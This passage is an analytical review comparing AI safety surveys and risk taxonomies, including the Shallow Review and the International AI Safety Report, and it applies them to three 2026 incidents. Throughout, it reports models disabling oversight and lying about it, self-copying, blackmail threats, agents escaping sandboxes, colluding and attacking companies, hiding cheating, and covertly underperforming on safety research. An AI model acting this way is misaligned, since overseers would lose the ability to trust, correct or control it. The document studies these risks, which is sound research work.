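Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the compilers then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Gavin Leech published his own impressions of the year separately in *AI in 2025* (2025), an essay he labels subjective. Keeping them separate was sensible because opinions about AI date faster than lists of papers. He judged that AI had become much more impressive in 2025 "but not proportionally more useful", and the explosion in coding agents that Kokotajlo and colleagues described followed within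 months.

### What it leaves out

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety defines AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It excludes misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, and society's resilience to AI. The definition includes "capability restraint", which means limiting what AI systems can do, but the review leaves out most of the work on it.

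The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety does not apply its limits very strictly. Its stated scope excludes misuse and general tests of capability, yet one entry lists 34 outputs on capability tests and another lists six on whether models know how to make biological or chemical weapons. The stated purpose of the weapons tests is to let people intervene before somebody misuses a model.

The catalogue also omits unpublished work, such as private documents and most conversations on chat servers. The compilers say this puts them "off by some additional unknown factor". The omission is probably largest for AI companies, which have commercial and security reasons to keep research private.

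The Shallow Review's compilers tried to include early research that is still hard to explain, but they say that they mostly failed and captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody could already write a paper. Anwar and colleagues chose such problems deliberately for their list of 18 challenges. The Shallow Review ended up with a similar bias unintentionally, because a catalogue of links can only contain things that somebody has written down. It will include little from a researcher who spends a year working out what the right question is.

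### The main branches

The first part of the catalogue covers AI companies. It puts safety staff at less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of the five companies it compares. The agendas fall into seven branches. The totals below are sums of the outputs in each entry, so they count some papers more than once.

| Branch | What the work does | Agendas | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Shapes or monitors a model's behaviour, mostly without examining its internal workings | 25 | 222 |
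| White-box safety | Examines a model's internal workings to explain, predict or change what it does | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | Tests models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | Uses mathematics and philosophy to study agents, goals and concepts | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | Starts from groups of people and AI systems instead of a single system | 6 | 62 |
| Make AI solve it | Uses AI systems to supervise, explain or improve other AI systems | 5 | 25 |
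| Safety by construction | Tries to build systems whose design gives some assurance of safety | 3 | 13 |

Black-box safety is the most varied branch. It includes control, training methods, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That reasoning might reveal a plan to cheat on a test, for example. Monitoring works only if the written reasoning matches what the model is doing and training does not teach the model to keep such plans out of it.

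Sparse coding is the largest agenda in the white-box branch, with 44 outputs. A single pattern of activity inside a language model usually mixes many concepts. Researchers use a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to break the pattern into a small number of "features", hoping that each will match one concept people can understand. If one feature stood for deception, a developer could watch for it.

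By 2025, evaluations had become so numerous that the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gave them their own branch, *Evals* (2025). Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 57 outputs, the most of any agenda. Only three outputs test whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers, although a system that could do this might be impossible to shut down. Several of the smaller agendas study whether the tests can be trusted. For example, a model that can tell a test from real use might deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

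Safety by construction includes "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for powerful systems that model the world without pursuing goals in it. Such a system could check a riskier AI agent's proposed actions. The idea resembles Drexler's suggestion that advanced AI need not be an agent. The Shallow Review estimates that one to ten people were working on Scientist AI full-time.

### A second classification, by problem

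The tree mainly groups agendas by method. The compilers also classified them by the problems that each would help solve if it succeeded, using a 2023 list of problems by David Dalrymple (davidad). Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 of them and describes them as the core challenges in one view of the field, the "orthodox" one. An agenda can be tagged with several problems or none.

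| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals that a system learns in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software supervising it | 13 |
| Very different goals give a system similar reasons to seek resources and survive | 8 |
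| A confined AGI might escape, for example by hiding messages in its output | 8 |
| A system that pursues a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| The process that makes the world safe from AI should be fair and sane | 4 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Minds or goals like those of humans are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Humans may be unable to negotiate over values with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
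| Preventing an AI catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| The plans needed to prevent one may be too complex for people to understand | 0 |

The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 tags, or 62 per cent.

A cross-classification like this can expose gaps that neither scheme would show alone. Only six agendas address corrigibility, four in the theory branch and two in the multi-agent branch. None is in the three largest branches, which contain most of the experiments on current models. The compilers estimated staff numbers for five of the six, totaling 13 to 45 people. A funder who saw only the tree would find a small section on corrigibility and might assume that the large branches also covered it.

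However, the gap arises partly because the compilers tagged whole agendas rather than individual papers. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* appears in two entries in the evaluations branch, and neither has the corrigibility tag, although one gives shutdown resistance as an example of what it covers. Google DeepMind's list of outputs includes another study of why models resist shutdown. Researchers were therefore doing experiments on the problem in 2025 that are not counted in the table.

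Fifteen of the 74 agendas have no tag. These include control and all six agendas under iterative alignment, which has the largest estimated staff in the catalogue. This work may still solve problems that are not on Dalrymple's list. People who do iterative alignment tend to expect that AI will improve smoothly and that developers will be able to correct faults as they appear, so they may not accept that Dalrymple's problems are the important ones. A list from another school of thought would produce different gaps. The zero at the bottom of the table may be partly due to wording, since work on supervising systems that people cannot fully check would also help with incomprehensible plans.

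The Shallow Review also labels many agendas by type of work, from engineering to philosophy, and by how difficult they assume alignment to be, using two scales from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An agenda aimed at the "worst case" is meant to work even if AI systems seek power and hide their intentions from the start. The method section defines the optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases, but not "average", the label given to many entries.

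### Why the counts do not measure progress

The existence of twenty-four agendas on specifying values might mean that the problem is close to being solved, or equally that nobody has found an approach good enough for researchers to abandon the others. A completely solved problem would soon have no active agendas.

The number also depends on how the compilers divided the research into agendas, and they write that they split and merged many as they worked. Four of the 24 are about training data: filtering it, generating it artificially, improving the quality of human judgements, and changing the stories about AI that models learn from. Another team could reasonably have combined these into one agenda, which would have lowered the count to 21. Each tag also records a guess about what would happen if the agenda succeeded, and the compilers did not estimate how likely success was.

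Counting outputs has a different weakness, because papers that find problems with a method also add to its count. Sparse coding has more outputs than any agenda except red-teaming, but it had a difficult year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Another paper found that autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, which is a problem if the features are supposed to be the concepts the model uses. That paper is one of the agenda's 44 outputs and is also listed among its criticisms. Similarly, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is both an output of chain-of-thought monitoring and a criticism of it. Such papers are valuable because they show researchers what to stop relying on, but a growing number of them is hardly a sign that a method works.

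Some of the lists also need tidying. For example, the list of 34 outputs on capability tests includes two works twice and a funder's call for research proposals.

### Invented titles

Soon after publication, a reader from the company AE Studio reported errors in the entry on its research. The entry listed three outputs with links to real work but titles that matched no existing paper or post, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". It also cited a nonexistent criticism, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", with a placeholder link containing the words "example-critique". The reader thought a language model had made up the titles by combining themes from the company's work, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

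Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* now lists the real titles and no longer includes the criticism. When another reader asked how far the compilers had relied on AI, they answered that they had written the review entirely themselves and had described their use of language models in the method section. According to that section, models extracted details such as titles from web pages, discarded irrelevant links, suggested an agenda for each remaining one, and helped with the final formatting. The compilers gave the models one simple task at a time and "closely watched and reviewed" the results.

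This account is probably honest, but the checks it describes were not enough. A language model used for extraction and formatting can omit a field or misspell a name, but it can also fill an empty field with something plausible. The placeholder link suggests that this happened here. People who skim a list of several hundred titles are unlikely to notice an invented one that sounds right.

At least two other errors remain in the forum version, both in the entry on artificially generated training data. That entry credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Said Boulite and colleagues, but the entry on inoculation prompting credits it to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The training data entry also credits a paper on "unsupervised elicitation" to Haotian Jiang and colleagues, but an earlier entry credits it to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. The credits to Boulite and Jiang are almost certainly wrong,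 because the training data entry lists Wichers and Wen among its notable researchers but not Boulite or Jiang.

Nobody knows the overall error rate, but estimating it would take fairly little work. Someone could draw 100 links at random and compare each title and author with the page it leads to. If all 100 were correct, the true error rate would probably be below 3 per cent, by the statistical rule of thumb that the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. In a catalogue of 800 links, that would still allow up to 24 errors. A simple program could compare every title. Checking only that the links work would not have caught the three invented titles, because their links worked.

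Relevant papers that a machine discards are harder to detect than irrelevant ones it keeps, because they don't appear in the review. The Shallow Review found "systematic omissions" in its automated search and filtering, so it set the filter to keep doubtful links and then checked everything kept by hand. The manual check removes bad inclusions but cannot recover papers the filter discarded. Slattery and colleagues had the same difficulty with their screening software, but they tested it against papers they already knew to be relevant. The Shallow Review has no published test of that kind. This matters little to a reader who wants to find out what is going on in a subject, but much more to one who wants to infer that nobody is working on a problem. The Shallow Review itself warns that a missing paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

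### Other maps of the same field

The compilers also asked an AI system to revise their taxonomy to fit the papers, and tried grouping the papers automatically, but they were not satisfied with the results. An earlier project had more success with a coarser map. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment papers and forum posts and had software group them by the similarity of their text, without giving it any categories. They found five clusters and then named them:

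- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment;
- alignment foundations, about basic theory;
- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, such as the language models of the time;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about learning and respecting human preferences.

Grouping texts with software makes it less likely that reviewers will favour the research they know personally, although people still choose the texts and name the clusters. But software can group texts only by their content, and two papers may belong to one agenda because their authors share a long-term aim that neither paper mentions. This may be why automatic grouping worked for five broad subjects but failed for about 70 agendas.

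Evaluations had no cluster of their own in 2022, but by 2025 they were one of the three largest branches. The boundary between tools and agents would be hard to draw today because developers now use language models as agents. The Shallow Review deliberately excludes governance, which was one of the five clusters in 2022.

The taxonomy that a postdoctoral researcher posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 sorts research by topic instead. It has 27 topics in seven groups, plus four neighbouring subjects such as fairness. It covers privacy, model theft, and watermarks that show who made a piece of content, none of which has an entry in the Shallow Review. It puts debate and weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one) under one topic, scalable oversight, while the Shallow Review gives each its own entry with people, funders and criticisms.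 Corrigibility is only one of several examples under a topic about the side effects of strong optimisation. A newcomer could learn what the subjects are from the forum taxonomy in ten minutes, but the Shallow Review is better for finding out who works on them and what they published in 2025.

It will become less useful for that as it ages, and the 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. The compilers expect the field to eventually grow too large for a list this detailed, even if language models help compile it. They told a reader that they were considering a continuously updated version.

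## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments, covers both misuse and accidents and judges how strong the evidence for each risk is. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* excludes misuse and does not rate how serious each danger is. Countries that attended the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the international report. The UK government (2025), as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the project finds a permanent international home.

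An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. They wrote it for policymakers facing what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean adopting measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They try to set out what is known and make no policy recommendations.

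### Who writes it and who has the last word

A team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition. Specialists commented on early drafts, and the writers then sent a combined draft to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Governments take part through this panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated members. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, whose companies build the strongest models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were, however, among the industry reviewers.

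The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out rules for the first edition, gives the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to agreement. If that fails, the chair decides, and panel members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition also gives the chair ultimate responsibility, though it describes the writing team as jointly having had full discretion over the content.

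No government can veto a sentence in the International AI Safety Report, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team can therefore work faster and has less need to soften its findings, but governments have not committed themselves to anything in the text. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it.

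Panel members can still influence the text. In *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, an Irish expert told Silicon Republic that Ireland had objected to how early drafts of the first edition treated human rights, and that later drafts dealt with the objection. But the 2026 edition has a narrower scope and leaves most questions of human rights, fairness and privacy to other bodies, so control over the scope probably matters more than control over the wording.

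### What counts as evidence

By the standards of health research, the International AI Safety Report is a very large narrative review. It draws on scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025 but gives no search procedure. The 2024 rules allow sources without peer review because the field moves quickly. They require such sources to be "high-quality" but don't define the term.

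The report does not mark preprints, so a reader has to look up the reference to find out whether a claim comes from one. It does put an asterisk on works published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of their authors at such companies, but some of these works lack one. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google.

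The asterisks matter most where companies hold much of the evidence, as they do for biological weapons. "Uplift studies" of this risk compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and soon out of date. A later study, reported in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, found that AI helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. This result is more believable because a company has reason to play it down, though a reputation for building powerful models also has commercial value. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm it.

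The rules also require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. The 2026 edition does this by describing each side's view. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. The writers acknowledge that they disagree among themselves on some points, but in such passages they do not say who holds which view.

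### Eight risks in three categories

The 2026 edition keeps the first edition's three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Here are the eight risks in these categories, with the state of the evidence at the end of 2025.

| Category | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images; little data on how common they are |
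| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI changes people's beliefs in experiments; few signs of widespread use in the real world |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to states use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Models match experts on many tests of knowledge; practical barriers may still stop novices |
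| Malfunctions | Reliability problems | Documented harm from invented legal citations and wrong medical advice |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Early signs of some of the necessary abilities, mostly in laboratories |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs | No visible effect on total employment; some decline for young workers in exposed occupations |
| Systemic risks | Loss of human autonomy | Early and mixed; in one study, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after months of using AI |

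Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, and gave human autonomy its own section. They narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that panel's first findings, in July 2026, covered subjects including human rights, the environment and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

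The categories are less separate than they appear in the table. The report lists manipulation under malicious use, but its section on manipulation also covers chatbots that make users dependent without anyone intending it. The section headed "Loss of control" covers only AI systems that actively evade their overseers, which the report classes as a malfunction. People could also lose control by gradually handing over so many decisions that they can no longer steer events, and the 2026 edition deals with part of that problem under human autonomy.

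### Grading the evidence for loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the eight risks to grade. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They had no cases to study, so they identified three conditions that would make it possible and looked for evidence of each.

First, an AI system would have to be able to deceive its overseers, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models had also begun to recognise when they were being tested. But they failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. In one experiment, though, a model copied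 files to a new server after researchers told it that the files were its own code and weights.

The second condition is a tendency to use such abilities against people's wishes. Existing systems sometimes do things that nobody intended. For example, an early version of one chatbot threatened to blackmail a user. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. The third condition is opportunity, which depends on where people deploy a system, what it can access and what it is permitted to do. A customer service chatbot has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent that manages cloud computers.

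The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". It also says there is too little evidence to predict whether today's behaviour will become more dangerous. Separating the three conditions is useful because each suggests a different precaution. For example, a company can limit a model's permissions even if nobody can measure its tendencies. But the report's section on loss of control gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether an "uncertain" likelihood means one in ten or one in ten thousand. Saeri and colleagues did ask their experts for probabilities, but those had their own problems.

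The grading of cyberattacks is more exact, because attacks happen every day and security companies record them. For each kind of attack, a table compares the recent trend with confirmed uses of AI and estimates how much AI contributed. AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. Its contribution to the theft of data and passwords seemed limited and probably secondary to other factors.

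### How quickly the assessment dates

Bengio's team published two Key Updates between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and risks. Bengio (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) wrote in its foreword that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication to keep up. The second, in November, covered safeguards. It reported that methods for training and monitoring models had improved, but that people often did not know how well those methods prevented harm.

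Several findings changed between the two editions. In January 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. A year later, the figure was about half an hour. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safety tests had become less trustworthy because more models could distinguish tests from real use. The second edition added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to much faster progress.

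*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. The second edition gives more space to ways of helping society absorb harm, such as strengthening critical infrastructure, but its chapter on managing risk still covers technical safeguards at length.

Later events have made the grade for loss of control look outdated. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. The OpenAI agents had communicated with one another before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that agents had acted against instructions and changed their answers to hide cheating (*Professor Yoshua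 Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

These incidents may fall short of the 2026 definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, but they contradict the view that such behaviour appears only in crude forms and in laboratories. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), however, rates loss-of-control scenarios as having "weak plausibility" and recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to them.

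### The Singapore Consensus

The International AI Safety Report classifies risks, while *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) classifies research problems. The Consensus came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and lists technical work that might make general-purpose AI more trustworthy. Song, Xue and colleagues leave out policy research and stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

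A committee of eight, including Bengio, wrote a draft using proposals from the first International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other works, among them the surveys by Anwar, Ji and Slattery and their colleagues. The committee sent the draft to all participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Participants spoke for themselves, not their employers. The committee mentions no vote or way to record dissent in its account of the process, so "consensus" here seems to mean a text that the drafters believed most participants could accept.

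Incompatible definitions made the drafting difficult. The committee fixed a meaning for each key term in this one document and did not claim that its definitions were better than others. It grouped the research problems into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, such as tests of dangerous abilities and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model.
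- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
- Control covers how to monitor a system after release and intervene when something goes wrong.

The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. For example, improving a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is development if the system includes the filter, but the filter is a control if the system is only the language model.

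Song and colleagues also identify research that rivals could safely share, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. One example is a common threshold for unacceptable risk, such as substantial help with cyberattacks. Looking for such research is a practical way to choose priorities for an international meeting, but it may favour problems on which cooperation is easy over those that matter most.

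A second meeting, with participants from 13 countries, led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) moved society's resilience from a subsection of control in the 2025 version to a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave priority to models whose weights anyone can download, which they estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that can tell when people are testing them. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

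The Singapore documents largely agree with the International AI Safety Report about what matters, but this is weak evidence that both are right. The first Singapore draft used the earlier assessment as a source, and Bengio helped direct both projects. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, also worked on the report's 2026 edition and both versions of the Singapore Consensus.

### When a list of risks becomes a rule

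Neither document is legally binding, but the EU's AI Act is, and it uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. In the International AI Safety Report, a systemic risk comes from the widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. In the Act, it comes from the abilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and has a significant impact. A biological attack planned with such a model would be malicious use under the report's scheme and a systemic risk under the Act.

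The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the Act applies to them either way. The Code names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
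- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

A company that signs must consider all four risks for each model the rules cover. It describes how each harm could occur, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

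An unlisted risk gets the same treatment only if the company decides that it is systemic. The Code requires signatories to look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then to judge which of them are systemic. Harm to users' mental health is one risk a company might have to judge. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that chatbots have played a part in suicides, sometimes by supporting people's harmful beliefs and plans. If a company reasonably concludes that its model could not cause such harm on a large enough scale, it does not have to treat the risk as systemic. It cannot exclude cyber offence in this way, because the Code already classifies that risk as systemic.

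Official lists of risks also differ between countries. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses mainly on weapons and cybersecurity. The two institutes could therefore examine the same model for different risks.

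### What remains unsettled

The Code largely leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. That is one of the questions examined by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They start from the process of managing risk instead of a list of risks, and review the literature on five stages:

1. Planning sets the scope, the aims and the criteria for acceptable risk.
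2. Identification looks for sources of risk and the events they could lead to.
3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
4. Evaluation decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Mitigation reduces it until it is.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems by why they persist. Some persist because scientists do not agree on an answer, some because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management methods, and some because organisations do not do what everybody agrees they should. More research might settle the first kind of problem, but it would do little to solve the third.

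Difficulties begin at the planning stage. Safety standards call for a manufacturer to state what its product is for, which is easy for an insulin pump but nearly impossible for a model that people use for tasks as different as homework and hacking. The developer also has to anticipate misuse, and the methods for doing so are immature. Many taxonomies of risk could help, including the one by Slattery and colleagues, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

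Standards define even the word "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a company could count losing a big customer as a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a standard for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues take their five stages from ISO 31000 and most of their content from Guide 51, because they are concerned with harm to people. A company that followed only ISO 31000 could manage its risks competently and still do too little to protect the public.

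They propose no solutions and do not claim that their list is complete. They also warn that a short list of problems does not mean a stage has few problems, since researchers may not yet understand that stage well enough to say what is wrong.

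## How the classifications compare on the same incidents

The seven surveys draw on different writing and sort different things, so a subject can be central to one and missing from another.

| Survey | Kind of review | Sources | Period | Works | Main exclusions | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Short list by specialists | Research the authors knew | To June 2016 | No fixed set | Misuse, privacy, fairness, security, transparency, policy | Five research problems |
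| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | Narrative review | Papers, research agendas, blog and forum posts | To 2018 | 209 references | No stated rules | Research problems, in seven clusters |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Narrative review | Research, past accidents, invented scenarios | To 2023 | No fixed set | Harms short of a catastrophe | Risks, by four sources |
| *The AI Risk Repository* | Meta-review | Published classifications of risk | To December 2025, mostly after 2020 | 74 documents | Commentaries; works not in English, or on one sector or one risk | 1,725 risks, by cause and by domain |
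| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Systematic review | Peer-reviewed papers and some preprints | To November 2023 | 383 papers | Forums; papers on one narrow domain or with no clear safety motive | Papers, by eight types of risk |
| *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | Catalogue | Papers, preprints, forum posts, company pages | December 2024 to November 2025 | 700 to 800 links | Misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights | 74 research agendas |
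| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Expert assessment | Scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence | To December 2025 | No fixed set | Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm | Eight risks, in three categories |

The choice of sources strongly affects how much of the field seems to be about superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh gave the label that includes existential risk to about 5 per cent of their mostly peer-reviewed papers. The Shallow Review, which also covers forums and company websites, judges that 26 of its 74 agendas (35 per cent) would help with the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its supervisors. These figures measure different things, since an agenda can help with a problem its researchers never mention, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in sources.

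Coverage of present harms varies just as much. Malicious use appears in 73 per cent of the Repository's documents, but Amodei and colleagues and the Shallow Review exclude it. Most of the Repository's documents mention the subdomain of unfair discrimination, but the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves it to other bodies. Readers should therefore check what a survey excludes before concluding that a missing subject is unimportant.

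Agreement between the surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the later surveys may have taken problems from the earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues built on the 2016 list of problems, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used the same list as a starting point for their citation search, and the Repository's 74 documents include the reviews by Everitt and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues.

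### Three events from autumn 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, according to Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo told Fortune that no collisions or injuries had resulted (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

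The second event is a fraud on the music streaming service Deezer, in which people upload AI-generated songs and use fake plays to collect royalties. Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but such tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of all plays. Up to 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent, according to company figures in PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* (2026). Wendel (2026) announced for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations by October 2026.

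The third event took place inside OpenAI, which reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the exact cause was still unknown.

The next table applies each scheme's definitions to the three events. It includes the four areas that Shah and colleagues use at Google DeepMind, because those areas are meant to guide a developer's response. A slash between categories means careful readers could disagree about which one applies, and "none" means no category fits.

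| Scheme | Cars in work zones | Music fraud | Worse safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Distributional shift / safe exploration | None | Scalable oversight / reward hacking |
| Everitt and colleagues | Safe learning | None / societal consequences | Value specification / reliability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on catastrophic risks | None (too small; closest is organisational risks) | None (too small; closest is malicious use) | None (too small; closest is rogue AIs) |
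| AI Risk Repository, by cause | AI / human; unintentional; after deployment | Human; intentional; after deployment | AI; intentional / other; before / after deployment |
| AI Risk Repository, by domain | Lack of capability or robustness | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation / devaluation of human effort | AI pursuing its own goals / lack of capability or robustness |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Non-stationary distributions / system misspecification | None / adversarial attack | Lack of control enforcement / undesirable behaviour |
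| Shallow Review | None | None | Both AI control and sandbagging |
| International AI Safety Report | Reliability problems / none | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Loss of control / reliability problems |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistakes | Misuse | Misalignment / mistakes |

On this reading, only seven of the 27 placements are clear, and no scheme gives all three events an undisputed place.

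The Waymo case is hard to classify because the cars did two different things. A car that drives into a work zone may have failed to recognise an unfamiliar arrangement of cones, which would be a failure caused by a change in conditions since training. A car that tries to get round the police may have recognised them but lacked a suitable rule, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would call system misspecification. Only Waymo's engineers could find out which explanation is right. Raji and Dobbe would also classify the case as a safe exploration problem, since they argued that companies in effect test unfinished cars on public roads.

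The Repository's classification also depends on how a report is worded, because its coders follow the author's exact words. They would attribute "the cars entered a closure" to AI and "Waymo deployed cars that could not cope with roadworks" to humans. Amodei and colleagues define an accident by its harmful results, so if nothing was hit and nobody was hurt, the event was a near miss and doesn't belong in a list of accidents. The department's word, "hazard", is the accurate one as Vidgen and colleagues define it.

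The music fraud fits easily into schemes that cover misuse. The fraudsters exploit a payment rule that counts plays instead of listeners, which resembles reward hacking, but the 2016 paper uses that term for an AI system gaming its own objective. A strict reader might call this fraud and not an AI risk, because the AI only makes songs inexpensive to produce, and an ordinary script could play them. A coder who started from a musician's complaint about lost income might classify it as devaluation of human effort instead.

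The third event is the hardest to place because most of the schemes depend on what the system was trying to do or what it knew. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by whether the AI knowingly causes harm. The International AI Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for systems that actively evade their overseers. Poor work can look the same whether a system held back or could do no better. The Repository also classifies risks by timing, which is difficult here because a company may use a model internally before releasing it.

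Shah and colleagues' scheme does best on these three events, partly because it has only four categories. But these are so broad that "mistakes" covers a car in a work zone, a chatbot's wrong answer and an overloaded power line. An investigator would learn more from the disputed entry in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's row, because choosing between its two categories requires finding out what went wrong.

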